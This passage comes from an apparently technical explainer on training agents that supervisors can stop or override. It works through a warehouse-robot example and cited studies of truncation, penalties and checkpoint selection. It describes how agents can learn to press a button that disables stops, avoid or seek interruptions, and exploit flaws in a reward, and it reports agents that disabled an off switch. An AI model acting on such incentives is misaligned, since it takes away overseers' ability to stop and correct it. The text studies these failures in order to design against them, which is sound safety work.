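Memory adds a problem that none of the proofs address. Conrad and colleagues' drone has a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past observations from step to step. During an override, this summary keeps updating on a flight path that the drone didn't choose. In paired simulations with and without an override, the memory held less usable information about the task after the override, and the risk of collision rose once the drone regained control. Conrad and colleagues then gave the network a signal showing which actions a supervisor had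 replaced, and processed it separately from the other observations. Their best design had 74% fewer collisions after overrides than the standard network, and it flew no worse when there were no overrides.

Truncation could make this weakness harder to notice. If the training code starts a new episode and clears the agent's memory after each override, the agent never practises carrying its memory through an override. It may learn the right values and still fly badly when a pilot hands back control.

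## When does truncation still leave a reason to avoid or seek stops?

Truncation replaces whatever follows a stop with the critic's estimate for the stored next state. The agent has a reason to avoid stops if that estimate is too low and to seek them if it is too high.

Small errors matter because the critic builds its estimates on one another. Suppose the supervisor stops the warehouse robot after half of its steps in room B, and the critic undervalues the state stored at each stop by an amount d. The value of working in B then has to satisfy

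V = 1 + 0.9 × (V − 0.5d)

so V = 10 − 4.5d. Once d exceeds 0.74, the robot prefers to stay in room A. Once it exceeds 0.22, little more than 2% of the correct value of 10, pressing the button that disables stops becomes a better plan than going straight to B. An overestimate of 0.22 raises the value of B to 11, and the robot would then prefer work that leads to stops over equally well-paid work that doesn't.

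When the critic has plenty of data from beyond the cut, truncation works reasonably well. In *SegBench-GC*, Shams (2026) trained an agent on a fixed dataset to steer a point through a maze to any given goal, using targets that each sum at most eight rewards. Shams inserted 35,000 artificial cuts, at about 3.5% of the eligible steps, but left every transition in the dataset. The agent reached its goals in 50.5% of trials when trained without the cuts, 39.1% when the cuts were recorded as truncations and 19.1% when they were recorded as terminal. Because rewards in this task are negative, recording the cuts as terminal raised 99.8% of the affected targets.

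The lunar lander experiment lacked a matched comparison like this one, although this one used arbitrary cuts instead of an overseer's stops. It isn't clear why the agent still did 11 points worse with truncation than without cuts. Near the cuts, the critic's estimates were on average almost the same as without cuts. Shams used only three training seeds, and their results varied widely. In a second task, a puzzle, the agent succeeded more often with truncation (58.5%) than without cuts (47.2%), and almost never with terminal recording (0.27%).

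An overseer's stop is harsher than these cuts because the steps after it never happen.

### A next state without training data

Suppose the supervisor always stops the robot as it enters room B, before it can do any work there. Each log entry then records a move from A to B, no reward and a truncation. The target for the move is 0.9 × V(B), but the critic never gets a target for V(B) because the robot never acts in B. If the values are stored in a table, V(B) keeps its initial value.

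If the initial value is 0, the move to B is worth 0, as with terminal recording, so the flag makes no difference even though it is correct. If the initial value is 20, the move appears to be worth 18, and the robot walks into B in every episode and is stopped at the door by the supervisor. The robot's choice of room depends only on whether the initial value is above 6.67.

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) proved a general version of this for Q-learning on a fixed set of transitions. The algorithm learns the correct values for a modified environment, where any action missing from the data ends the episode immediately with a reward equal to that action's initial value estimate.

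A neural network doesn't keep its initial value for B, because training on other states changes that value too. *For SALE* (2023), which studies how networks represent states and actions, calls the resulting estimate for an unseen state-action pair "effectively a guess". Researchers call the inaccuracy of such estimates *extrapolation error*.

The guess can be too high. In the robot experiments of *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, some states from failed trials received overly optimistic values because they looked like states from successful ones. Choosing the best action adds to the problem because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the maximum tends to pick the action with the most optimistic error, and bootstrapping then passes that error on to other estimates. If a critic's guesses for ten untried actions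 in B scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the highest averages about 1.5.

An agent normally corrects an overestimate by going to the overrated place, earning less than expected and lowering its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that an agent learning from a fixed dataset can't do this. A supervisor who always stops the robot at the door also prevents the correction, even though the robot keeps collecting new data.

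The usual remedies for extrapolation error make the robot more likely to avoid stops. According to *SMAC* (2026), a paper on agents that learn first from stored data and then from experience, most methods keep the agent's actions close to the data, restrict the actions that the learning target can use, or lower the estimates for unseen actions. These methods suit an agent that should avoid situations its data doesn't cover, but the warehouse robot's data ends wherever the supervisor steps in.

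*Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) uses a pessimistic method as a baseline, which gives every untried action the lowest possible value. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, that value is −10. The robot would then value the move to B at −9, even lower than under terminal recording.

TD3 and SAC have a milder form of this pessimism because they use the lower of two critics' estimates. Those estimates are likely to differ most where the critics have no data. Fujimoto and colleagues use a similar minimum in their method and note that it penalises unfamiliar states. Agents trained with TD3 or SAC may therefore tend to avoid stops that always come at the same place, which would be worth testing.

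A better algorithm can't supply the missing information. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes a task in which one of two first actions leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but only after a long stretch that looks the same either way. If a learner is given only short segments from that stretch, no algorithm can guarantee choosing the better action, even with unlimited data. In that task, the designer has the data that the segments leave out and could put it back, but if the supervisor always stops the robot at the same point, nobody has data on what would happen afterward.

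**Letting the robot act first.** A single working step in B gives the critic a target for V(B), so a designer can delay the stop slightly. Pronovost and colleagues delayed every stop in Lunar Lander by 4 to 64 steps, and their agents still landed successfully in at least 99% of episodes. The extra steps of bad flying do no harm in a simulation, but on a real machine the delay works only where the first few steps are harmless.

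Orseau and Armstrong's proofs already require letting some stops pass at random, but it can take many passes for this to work. With a learning rate of 0.1, an initial value of 0 and one update per step, the critic needs about 110 working steps in B before going there looks better than staying in A, and about 230 before it looks better than pressing the button. If one stop in twenty passes and each pass allows one working step, the agent needs about 2,200 and 4,600 visits to get that many steps. A replay buffer reduces these numbers by reusing each step many times.

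In Lunar Lander, Pronovost and colleagues made the overseer miss warranted stops at random, which hardly affected learning. The success rate stayed at 99% when the overseer missed nine in ten stops and was still 95% when it missed 99 in 100. These miss rates apply to each step, so the overseer had further chances to stop a bad manoeuvre. An overseer that missed nine in ten would still stop a bad ten-step manoeuvre about 65% of the time.

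Ignoring a stop is a safety risk because the robot continues when the supervisor wanted it to stop. Orseau and Armstrong offer one schedule in which the share of ignored stops depends on the number of visits to a state and can fall to 1% after 10,000 visits. That may be acceptable if the only risk is that the robot gets wet, but no rate is acceptable if the stop keeps a robot's arm away from a person. A designer can always enforce serious stops, but the robot then learns B's value only from the milder occasions.

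### No practice beyond the stop

Even an accurate critic can lead the robot to avoid a place where stops are common. Suppose the robot occasionally gets to work in B, but stops usually cut its visits short, so it never becomes good at the job. If its untrained policy would earn 0.3 per step there, B is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 and going there is worth 2.7. Staying in A is worth 6, so the robot stays there. The estimate of 3 is correct for the robot's current policy, but B would be worth 10 to a skilled robot, and by staying in A the robot doesn't get the practice it needs to become skilled.

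Lack of skill alone gives the robot no reason to press the button, because it would be just as clumsy afterwards. But suppose it pressed the button in some early episodes and then worked in B long enough to become good at it. If the robot learns separately for each setting of the button, as it would with a table, it works well in B only when stops are disabled, because that is when it practised. B is then worth 10 with stops disabled and 3 with stops enabled, so pressing the button is worth 8.1, more than staying in A. A neural network may carry the skill over to the other setting, but it is not guaranteed to.

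Unjustified stops reduce the agent's practice, whereas missed stops remove no data. In Pronovost and colleagues' tests, this lost practice lowered landing success when unjustified stops were very frequent. Success was still 97% when these stops would interrupt 40% of normal-length episodes, but fell to 85% when they would interrupt 95%.

Frequent unjustified stops leave the agent with little data from the end of a landing. If every uninterrupted landing takes equally long and each step carries the same risk of an unjustified stop, the last quarter of the landing supplies about 9% of the data when stops interrupt nine in ten episodes, and about 2% when they interrupt 99 in 100. Without such stops, it supplies 25%.

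How an algorithm stores its data also affects its estimates for states after a stop. If no episode in a PPO or A2C batch got past the stop, the batch has no data on those later states, but updates for other states can still shift the network's estimates there. A replay buffer keeps the rare long episodes for longer, but they remain a small share of the samples, and newer data eventually overwrite them. Sampling them more often helps only if the buffer contains some. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) notes that reweighting can't reconstruct state-action pairs missing from the buffer.

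The overseer's own steps could fill this gap, since an off-policy algorithm can learn from them. But an agent often learns poorly from data that it didn't generate. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents on Atari video games. Both agents in a pair had the same design and learned from the same data in the same order, but only one of them played. The agent that didn't play generally failed to learn the game well. Halfway through training, the two agents' choices of the best action differed in more than 75% of states on average.

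When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent exactly the learning targets that the active agent used, it still failed in all but the easiest games. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but doesn't cause it. The main cause is that the network extrapolates wrongly to actions that are rare in the data. A passive learner never tries these actions, so its errors go uncorrected.

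An agent can also lose a skill it already has. In another test, the researchers copied a trained agent, let the original keep playing without further learning, and trained the copy on the original's play. The copy played well at first but quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. A robot that knows how to work in B could therefore lose that skill if it began learning about B only from the overseer's driving.

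When the passive agent's own play supplied 10–20% of its training data, the gap between the two agents shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. This supports letting a robot finish some of its episodes, although the percentages come from video games without an overseer and may not carry over.

A designer can place a simulated robot at the points where the supervisor usually stops the real one and let it continue from there. This trains the policy as well as the critic and puts nobody at risk during training. However, the robot may be unsafe once deployed if the simulator misrepresents the conditions that lead to stops. For example, a robot that practised in a simulated yard without slippery ground may go out in the rain as readily as in dry weather.

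Such practice also makes the robot better at whatever the supervisor keeps interrupting. That is the aim when the robot is carrying boxes, but it would be a bad idea if the supervisor were stopping it for driving too close to people. On real hardware, the supervisor can let the robot work in the yard without interruption on dry days. This takes up working time and, again, teaches the robot only about good conditions.

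### A stored state that shows the stop

The code may cut the recording too late, so that the next state already shows the stop. Suppose the supervisor freezes the robot and the code ends the recording a few steps later. The frozen steps give no reward and lead only to more frozen steps, so the critic learns that a frozen robot has value 0. The target for the last working step is then 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and the value of working in B falls to 1.82, the same as with terminal recording, even though the log contains no termination flag.

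If work earned −1 per step instead, carrying on would be worth −10. The critic would still value the frozen state at 0, so the robot would have a reason to get itself stopped.

Signs of a stop include a warning light, a person walking towards the robot, or motors that have lost power. How the critic values states with such a sign depends on what the training data contain after it. If a warning light comes on and the robot keeps working normally for a while, the critic learns that states with the light on are worth about as much as any others. If the light appears only in the last observation, the critic has to extrapolate from other states, as it probably did with the extra signal in Möhn's cart-pole environment.

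The evidence is thin because none of the experiments on stopped agents compares the same truncated stop with and without a visible sign. A designer can run a simple version of this test by giving a trained critic the same state with the light on and with it off. In the two-room example, the robot would have a reason to press the button if the light lowered the critic's estimate by more than 0.22.

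The main remedy is to store an observation from before the sign appears. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains legged robots with SAC, similarly handles time limits by storing the state immediately before the simulator resets the robot, and the critic re-estimates that state's value at every update. For a freeze, the code should store the first observation after the robot's own last action, before the brakes engage.

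An observation from before the last action would be too early. If that action sent the robot's arm towards a shelf, the observation wouldn't show it, and the critic would credit the action with a safe position the robot had already left.

When a camera captures the sign of a coming stop, such as a light, a designer can mask that part of the image, or switch the light on at random during ordinary work so that it no longer predicts a stop. The second method is easy, but people nearby may learn to ignore the light, which is a problem if it also warns them about the robot.

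Hiding the signal can deprive the agent of information it needs to act well. Conrad and colleagues' drone, for example, recovered better from overrides when it received such a signal. One way to keep that benefit is to give the signal to the policy but not to the critic. The drone can then use the signal to recover control, while its learning targets stay the same whether the signal is on or off.

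### Choosing agents by their score

During training, developers usually save many versions of an agent, called *checkpoints*, and keep the one that scores best. If they measure the score while the supervisor is still stopping the agent, they favor checkpoints that avoid stops, even if no critic learned to favor avoiding them.

Suppose a test episode lasts up to 100 steps, starts in room A and ends early if the supervisor stops the robot. The average total rewards, without discounting, are as follows:

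| What the checkpoint does | Score with stops | Score without stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in A | 60 | 60 |
| Goes to B and works | 2 | **99** |
| Presses the button, then goes to B | **98** | 98 |

Truncation teaches the robot to go to B, but that checkpoint ranks last when the test includes stops. Dividing the reward by the number of steps doesn't solve the problem, because the robot has to walk to B again after each stop. Going to B earns 0.67 per step, while pressing the button earns 0.98.

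A checkpoint can press the button even when the robot has no reason to, because training is noisy and some checkpoints pick up odd behaviors. If each of 20 independent checkpoints had a 5% chance of pressing the button, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one did.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe an incentive as present if some behaviour would improve an agent's performance, and as hidden if the agent learns as though the incentive were absent. Truncation hides the incentive to avoid stops from the critic but doesn't remove it. The robot still collects less reward when the supervisor stops it, so any process that selects for collected reward can reveal the incentive.

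Krueger and colleagues' experiments show how this can happen. In one, an agent repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Defecting raised its reward by half a point immediately but lowered it by a whole point in the next round. They set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should have ignored the next round and defected, which it did with ordinary training.

They then added population-based training, which trains several agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies their training settings. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, although each agent's learning rule still ignored the future. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more likely.

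In the warehouse, the critic would discourage each robot from pressing the button, because pressing it wastes a step, while selection would keep copying the robots that press it. The more often selection copied them, the less time the critic would have to train them out of pressing it. None of these experiments combines truncation with population-based training, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

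Evolution strategies are the extreme case because they learn only by selection. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, agents trained with them disabled the off switch.

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves agents between copies of the environment so that one agent's investment benefits another. It greatly reduced cooperation in their small test, although the rate was still as high as 20% in some settings. It failed in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had increased the system's influence on its users' interests. Swapping might help with the robot if a disabled button stayed disabled for the next robot, but it wouldn't help if the robot avoided stops by staying in A, because that robot would keep the whole benefit.

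**Scoring checkpoints on unstopped runs.** A more direct remedy is to switch off the stops during testing, as Pronovost and colleagues do in simulation. Working in B then scores highest, but only by 99 to 98, so a little noise could still give the top score to a checkpoint that presses the button. Developers should therefore also count button presses and reject any checkpoint with one or more.

On real hardware, unstopped tests are dangerous because nobody intervenes when an untested checkpoint does something unsafe. Testing in simulation avoids this danger if the simulator is good enough. Otherwise, developers can keep the supervisor in place and add to each stopped run's reward an estimate of the reward that would have followed. They should use one separate critic to make this estimate for all checkpoints, because if each checkpoint's own critic made it, the highest-scoring checkpoint could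 be the one whose critic overestimates most.

Unstopped scores also include all the reward a robot earns through dangerous behaviour. A checkpoint that takes boxes off the shelves by driving into them might score very well when nobody steps in. Developers therefore still need a separate record of how often the supervisor would have stopped each checkpoint, and why.

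## When should an agent learn from being stopped?

The reason for a stop also matters during training. So far, the warehouse supervisor has mostly stopped the robot because of rain, which isn't the robot's fault. But people often stop a machine because it has just done something wrong or is about to. An agent that ignores those stops wastes some of its best feedback, and recording them as truncation can even make a dangerous place look safe to the agent.

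### Dangers that only the supervisor notices

Suppose each working step in room B has a 10% chance of a crash, which gives a reward of −50 instead of 1 and ends the task. The supervisor can hear a loose wheel before each crash, but the robot has no microphone. The supervisor always stops the robot in time, so its log contains only steps that earned 1, and with truncation the critic values B at 10.

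Without the supervisor, the value of working in B has to satisfy

V = 0.9 × (1 + 0.9V) + 0.1 × (−50)

which gives V = −21.6. As with the worthless boxes, the supervisor reacts to something that the robot's state leaves out, and here truncation overvalues B by more than 30.

This does no harm while the supervisor keeps listening, but it can once the supervisor leaves, because the robot will still head for B. Working there unsupervised would be better than staying in A only if fewer than about one step in 171 led to a crash.

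The robot would learn more from a less reliable supervisor. If the supervisor missed one crash in ten, crashes would make up about 1.1% of the logged working steps. The critic would then value B at 4.0, and the robot would stay in A. Allowing crashes is a bad way to teach a robot, but the example shows that a long record of successful rescues is no evidence that the robot can work alone.

Recording the stops as terminations happens to give the right decision here. B's value is then 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26, so going there is worth 4.74 and the robot stays in A. But B would get the same value if the supervisor stopped the robot equally often because of rain.

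A better remedy is to record the crashes the supervisor foresaw. For each prevented crash, the code can add a working step with a reward of −50 and `terminated` set to 1, since a crash would have ended the task. The log then contains crashes in the right proportion, which gives B a value of −21.6. This works only if the supervisor is usually right, because every false alarm adds a crash that would not have happened.

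### Agents trained to avoid stops

Several researchers have deliberately taught agents to avoid stops. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a small electric car to follow a road with a safety driver on board. The car's reward was its forward speed, and an episode ended when the driver took over. The code set the value of everything after the takeover to zero, so the critic in effect learned how far the car would get before the next one. Recording takeovers as terminal thus penalised them without an explicit penalty in the reward. After 11 training episodes and about 15 minutes of driving, the best version covered a 250-metre road without a takeover, while a car that drove straight ahead needed 11 takeovers.

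Kendall and colleagues point out that such an agent may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in the UK, much as the warehouse robot avoids room B. Some takeovers also weren't the car's fault, for example when someone else wanted to use the road. The safety driver could then "undo" the episode, which restored the model to its earlier state. Recording these takeovers as truncations would have kept the preceding driving as training data.

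In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) combined overrides with a penalty. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched an agent play an Atari game and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe, such as losing a life. The game continued with a safe action, and the agent received a penalty for the action it had proposed. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over permanently. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001.

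Saunders and colleagues also tried the penalty without the blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, but the agent never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned. An agent that rarely makes a mistake has little recent data on the penalty for it, and further training can erase what it learned. Even the blocked agent still attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 episodes. The attempts ceased only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always choose its most likely action. A penalty can therefore make stops rarer without removing the need for them.

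In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) went further and removed the task reward. Their agent gets a reward of −1 for the step before an expert intervenes and 0 for every other step. They argue that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the car should learn to avoid situations that require this, rather than learn to slam on the brakes itself.

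This depends on when the expert intervenes. In simulation, Luo and colleagues compared an expert who usually intervened when the agent's action was clearly worse than the expert's own with one who intervened at random. On a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score, the results averaged over experts of different skill were:

| Task | Informed interventions | Random interventions |
|---|---|---|
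| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | 78 | 35 |
| Two-legged walking | 104 | 67 |
| One-legged hopping | 109 | 91 |

With the least skilled expert on the walking task, the gap was 103 to 19. So an expert who performs badly can still teach well by intervening at the right moments. With a person intervening, a real robot arm learned to insert a peg in about 20 minutes and then succeeded every time.

### Many ways to avoid a stop

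A stop rules out one way of behaving but doesn't show the agent what to do instead. Pronovost and colleagues express this geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a many-sided solid, and the policies with the fewest stops make up one of its faces.

The size of that face depends on how much information the stops provide. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from an expert's, the face is a single point, the expert's policy. If the supervisor stops only one action in one state, the face contains a large number of policies, many of them useless.

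In one test, the overseer stopped the lunar lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF learned to avoid stops by staying off the ground, so it never landed. In another task, a simulated running robot trained the same way bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that among policies that avoid stops, RLIF's objective favors only varied actions. Their own method, RIFT, favors the stop-avoiding policies closest to its prior policy, so it landed in the same test. The prior has to contain some knowledge of the task, though. When they used a prior that was trained only on stops and succeeded about half the time, RIFT hardly changed the prior's success rate.

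RIFT also performed much better with a slow overseer. With no delay, RLIF landed successfully in 62% of episodes. With delays of 4 to 20 steps, its success rate was between 27% and 46%, and with a delay of 64 steps it was 2%. RIFT's success rate stayed at about 99% throughout. A delayed penalty falls on a step that may have had nothing to do with the mistake, and RLIF has no other source of information to compensate.

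The comparison puts RLIF at some disadvantage because Luo and colleagues' agent also learns from the expert's corrections, while the emergency stops in these tests end the run without providing any. RIFT's advantage disappeared at the highest rate of unjustified stops, where both methods succeeded about 60% of the time.

Both the penalty and the truncation appear in RIFT's learning target. Leaving out the terms that involve the prior policy, it is

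target = −e + γV(s′)

where e is 1 if a stop occurred and 0 otherwise. The first term is a penalty that the designer chose, and the second keeps the value of the future, which terminal recording would remove. For an agent that also has a task reward r, the designer can choose a penalty c per stop:

target = r − ce + γV(s′)

On average, this lowers the value of an action by c times its stop probability. With c = 0, it is plain truncation.

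### The penalty and the button

Even a small penalty can bring back the incentive to disable stops. In the original two-room example, with a stop after half of the working steps in B and no crashes, the value of working there satisfies

V = 1 − 0.5c + 0.9V

so V = 10 − 5c. The robot's options from room A are then worth:

| Penalty per stop | Stay in A | Go to B | Press the button, then go to B |
|---|---|---|---|
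| 0 | 6 | **9** | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 6 | **8.55** | 8.1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.75 | **8.1** |
| 1 | 6 | 4.5 | **8.1** |

Any penalty above 0.2, a fifth of the reward for one working step, makes pressing the button the best plan. Without a button, the robot would stay in A if the penalty were above 0.67.

The button is attractive because it removes the penalty without requiring the robot to work any differently. The designer can remove this incentive by penalising the cause of the stop rather than the stop. Suppose the supervisor stops the robot whenever it drives too close to people. If a sensor measures the distance, the code can subtract c from the reward every time the robot gets too close, whether or not anyone stops it. The code can then record the stop as an ordinary truncation with no penalty.

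If the robot gets too close on half of its working steps, B is still worth 10 − 5c, but now the button doesn't affect that value. Going straight to B is worth 9 − 4.5c, and pressing the button first is worth 0.9 times as much, so whenever B is worth visiting, pressing the button only wastes a step. The robot can still raise its reward by keeping its distance, which is what the supervisor wanted.

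A limit on the number of stops has the same weakness as a penalty on stops. Going to B leads to a discounted total of 4.5 stops. If the designer allows only one, the best plan within the limit is to press the button, which gives a return of 8.1 and no stops. Chane-Sane and colleagues' four-legged robot doesn't have this problem because its limits apply to measured quantities such as joint torque, which is just as high when nobody is watching.

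Many causes of a stop are harder to measure than distance or torque. A classifier such as the Blocker can replace the sensor, because it learns from the supervisor's decisions which actions to stop. A designer could use its output as the penalty, or train a separate safety critic to predict how many such actions the agent will take. The classifier has to keep running after someone disables the button. Its input must not show whether the button works or a supervisor is present, or it may learn that no action needs stopping when nobody is there to intervene.

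The agent may also find mistakes that the classifier doesn't recognise. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented most of these deaths for 16 million frames. Then the agent discovered it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to intervene. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

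Collecting the labels can also take a long time. In Pong, the person needed about four hours to label 120 attempted catastrophes, because the agent attempted one roughly every 166 observations. If it had attempted one in every 100,000, collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days. A classifier is therefore most practical for mistakes that agents make often and early.

### When people actually step in

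RLIF and RIFT penalize the last action before a stop. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found that this action is often no worse than usual. They recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. Relative to the best available action, the arm's choices were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. Takeovers instead came after steps in which the arm had made little progress or lost some.

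They turned this into a model that predicts a takeover when progress stalls. On data it had not seen, the model caught 61% of takeovers, against 45% for a model based on the quality of the current action. Only 17.5% of the takeovers predicted by the first model happened, and only 11% of those predicted by the second.

With real people supervising two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. By contrast, Luo and colleagues succeeded on a real arm, where an expert user supplied the interventions. A person who knows that every intervention counts as a reward of −1 may time interventions more carefully than one who just wants to help the robot.

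Several recent robot-learning methods assign blame more cautiously. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) spreads the penalty over the three steps before a takeover, in amounts of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05. It penalizes only the first two takeovers in an episode, so the penalties total less than 0.2 per episode, while completing the task earns 10. The cap also limits how much penalty the robot could escape by preventing takeovers.

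Iavorskaia and colleagues' robot learns corrections to an existing policy, partly by imitating what the operator does after taking over. They tested the method on an easy task, fitting a peg into a hole, and removed each part in turn. The full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes, and the robot still needed frequent help. Without the imitation, it reached only 20%. On this task, the operator's corrections taught the robot far more than the penalty did, but the penalty saved the operator a lot of time.

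The timing of the penalty also matters. In *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid robot learned to erase a whiteboard from data that included human takeovers. After taking over, an operator has to adjust to the robot's position before starting the recovery. With all other settings the same, the robot succeeded 65% of the time when the penalty came after this adjustment and 50% when it came at the start of the takeover. In the second case, the operator's adjustments counted as part of the recovery in the training data. The difference comes from a single task, so its size may not carry over to others.

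### Rewarding the correction

Teegavarapu and colleagues reward the steps that a person controls instead of penalising the steps before the person takes over. The bonus encourages the robot to explore what the person did without forcing it to copy every movement. Copying every movement would be unwise because about 30% of the human corrections in their data moved the arm further from its goal.

A bonus for corrections can give the robot a reason to seek takeovers. Bootstrapping would spread the bonus back to the states before a takeover, so the mistakes that made someone step in would look valuable. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this with two critics. The first learns only from the task reward. The second adds the bonus and guides the robot's actions, but it uses the first critic's estimate of future reward. The bonus therefore affects the value of the corrected steps but not earlier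 ones.

With a single critic, performance fell as the bonus grew, but with two it was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. On a real two-armed robot, the method put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of trials, while the best competing method never completed the task.

The same arrangement might work for penalties, although Teegavarapu and colleagues tested only a bonus. In the two-room example, even with a penalty of 1 per stop, the first critic would still value B at 10, so from room A, going to B would be worth 9 and pressing the button 8.1. Once in B, the robot would still prefer ways of working that don't lead to stops. But if the button were inside room B, a penalty above 2 would make pressing it look best. The robot also wouldn't learn from a mistake made several steps before the stop, which is a serious drawback if people mostly react to stalled progress.

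### Matching the signal to the stop

Corrections are most useful when the supervisor can do the task better than the agent. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) proposes following people in states where they can intervene reliably and relying on the critic elsewhere. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats interventions as evidence of what the person prefers, rather than as demonstrations to copy, and uses them to directly influence how the policy changes.

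An agent can also learn from people without any reward. *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) trains a policy to predict which of two actions a person would prefer. In unfamiliar situations, the agent pauses and asks before it acts. It has no total reward that an interruption could reduce. The agent is short-sighted at first because it learns which single action looks better, so the method gradually asks for preferences between longer stretches of behaviour. Frye and Feige tested the method in small gridworlds, with a program that gave perfect answers in place of a person. It suits tasks where people know the dangers well and have time to answer questions.

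For an agent that does learn from reward, what to add to truncation depends on why people stop it:

| Reason for the stop | What to add to truncation |
|---|---|
| Rain, the end of a shift or another user | Nothing |
| A fault that a sensor can measure | A penalty or limit on the measured quantity |
| A fault that people recognise but can't define | A classifier trained on their decisions |
| A mistake that the supervisor can put right | The corrections, as examples or with a bonus |
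| A danger that the robot can't sense | A new sensor, or a log entry for the accident that the supervisor foresaw |
| A fault, when the supervisor has only a stop button | A small penalty, as long as the agent can't disable the button |

One supervisor may stop the same robot for all of these reasons in a single day. Kendall and colleagues' safety driver sorted the stops as they happened, and a warehouse could do the same with two buttons, one for faults and one for everything else. If nobody knows the reason for a stop, plain truncation is a sensible default while a supervisor remains on duty. The code can add a penalty to the stored step once someone has reviewed the stop.

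## Does the rule carry over to language models and to agents that plan?

The warehouse robot's training code uses a critic to estimate the rewards that would have followed a stop. Many methods for training language models have no critic, so they have no such estimate to use when a stop is recorded as truncation.

A language model writes its answer one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. In maths and programming, the training code usually gives a single reward at the end of each attempt, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common method, *group relative policy optimization* or GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the results. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system that builds on GRPO, gives the advantage of an attempt as

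advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the attempt gets this same advantage. The group mean replaces PPO's critic as the baseline, but it can't estimate the value of a partial answer.

### A stopped attempt in a group

Suppose a model attempts a problem four times. Two answers are right, one is wrong, and an overseer stops the fourth attempt before it reaches an answer. The code can handle the stopped attempt in several ways, which lead to these advantages:

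| Treatment of the stopped attempt | Each right answer | Wrong answer | Stopped attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score it 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it out of the group | 0.71 | −1.41 | none |
| Count it as 0 in the mean, but don't learn from it | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Score it 0.75, from trial continuations | 0.76 | −1.68 | 0.15 |

Scoring a stopped attempt 0 corresponds to recording the stop as termination. It makes the model less likely to repeat anything it did in that attempt, even if the attempt was going well.

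Leaving out the stopped attempt has the same effect, apart from the scale of the numbers, as assuming that it would have scored 2/3, the average of the others. That is reasonable if stops are random. If they fall mainly on attempts that are going wrong, deletion again makes a way of working that often gets stopped look better than it is, because its failures are missing from the data.

The third treatment does not train on the stopped attempt's tokens but still rewards finishing. The advantages of the three finished attempts add up to 1 instead of 0, so on average training makes finished attempts more likely.

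The last row is the closest to truncation. The code restarts the attempt from its saved text several times in a sealed-off copy of the environment and averages the results, which here are three successes out of four. This takes extra computation and requires copying any files or programs the model was working on.

### What length limits teach

Training code often cuts off language models' attempts, mostly because they reach a limit on length, time or computing power. Few of these cuts involve oversight, but they still show what a model can learn when a stop is recorded as truncation or as termination.

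*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a maths model whose attempts were at first limited to about 8,000 tokens. About 40% of attempts hit the limit and received a score of 0. The model learned to avoid the limit before it got better at maths. Over the first 100 training steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because fewer attempts hit the limit, while accuracy on finished attempts fell sharply.

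The Skywork team also tried leaving attempts cut off at the token limit out of the group. This raised accuracy on finished attempts, but overall accuracy fell and a growing share of attempts hit the limit. The team likened this to reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in its reward. Counting cut-off attempts in the group's mean score without learning from them gave results in between. When the models could later use up to 32,000 tokens, all three methods gave equal accuracy. The team kept scoring cut-off attempts as zero because this led to shorter answers.

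Leaving out cut attempts can also distort a critic. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, consider PPO with cut attempts missing from the updates of both the policy and the critic. They prove that, if the critic is accurate, training then maximises

E[reward | the attempt finishes]

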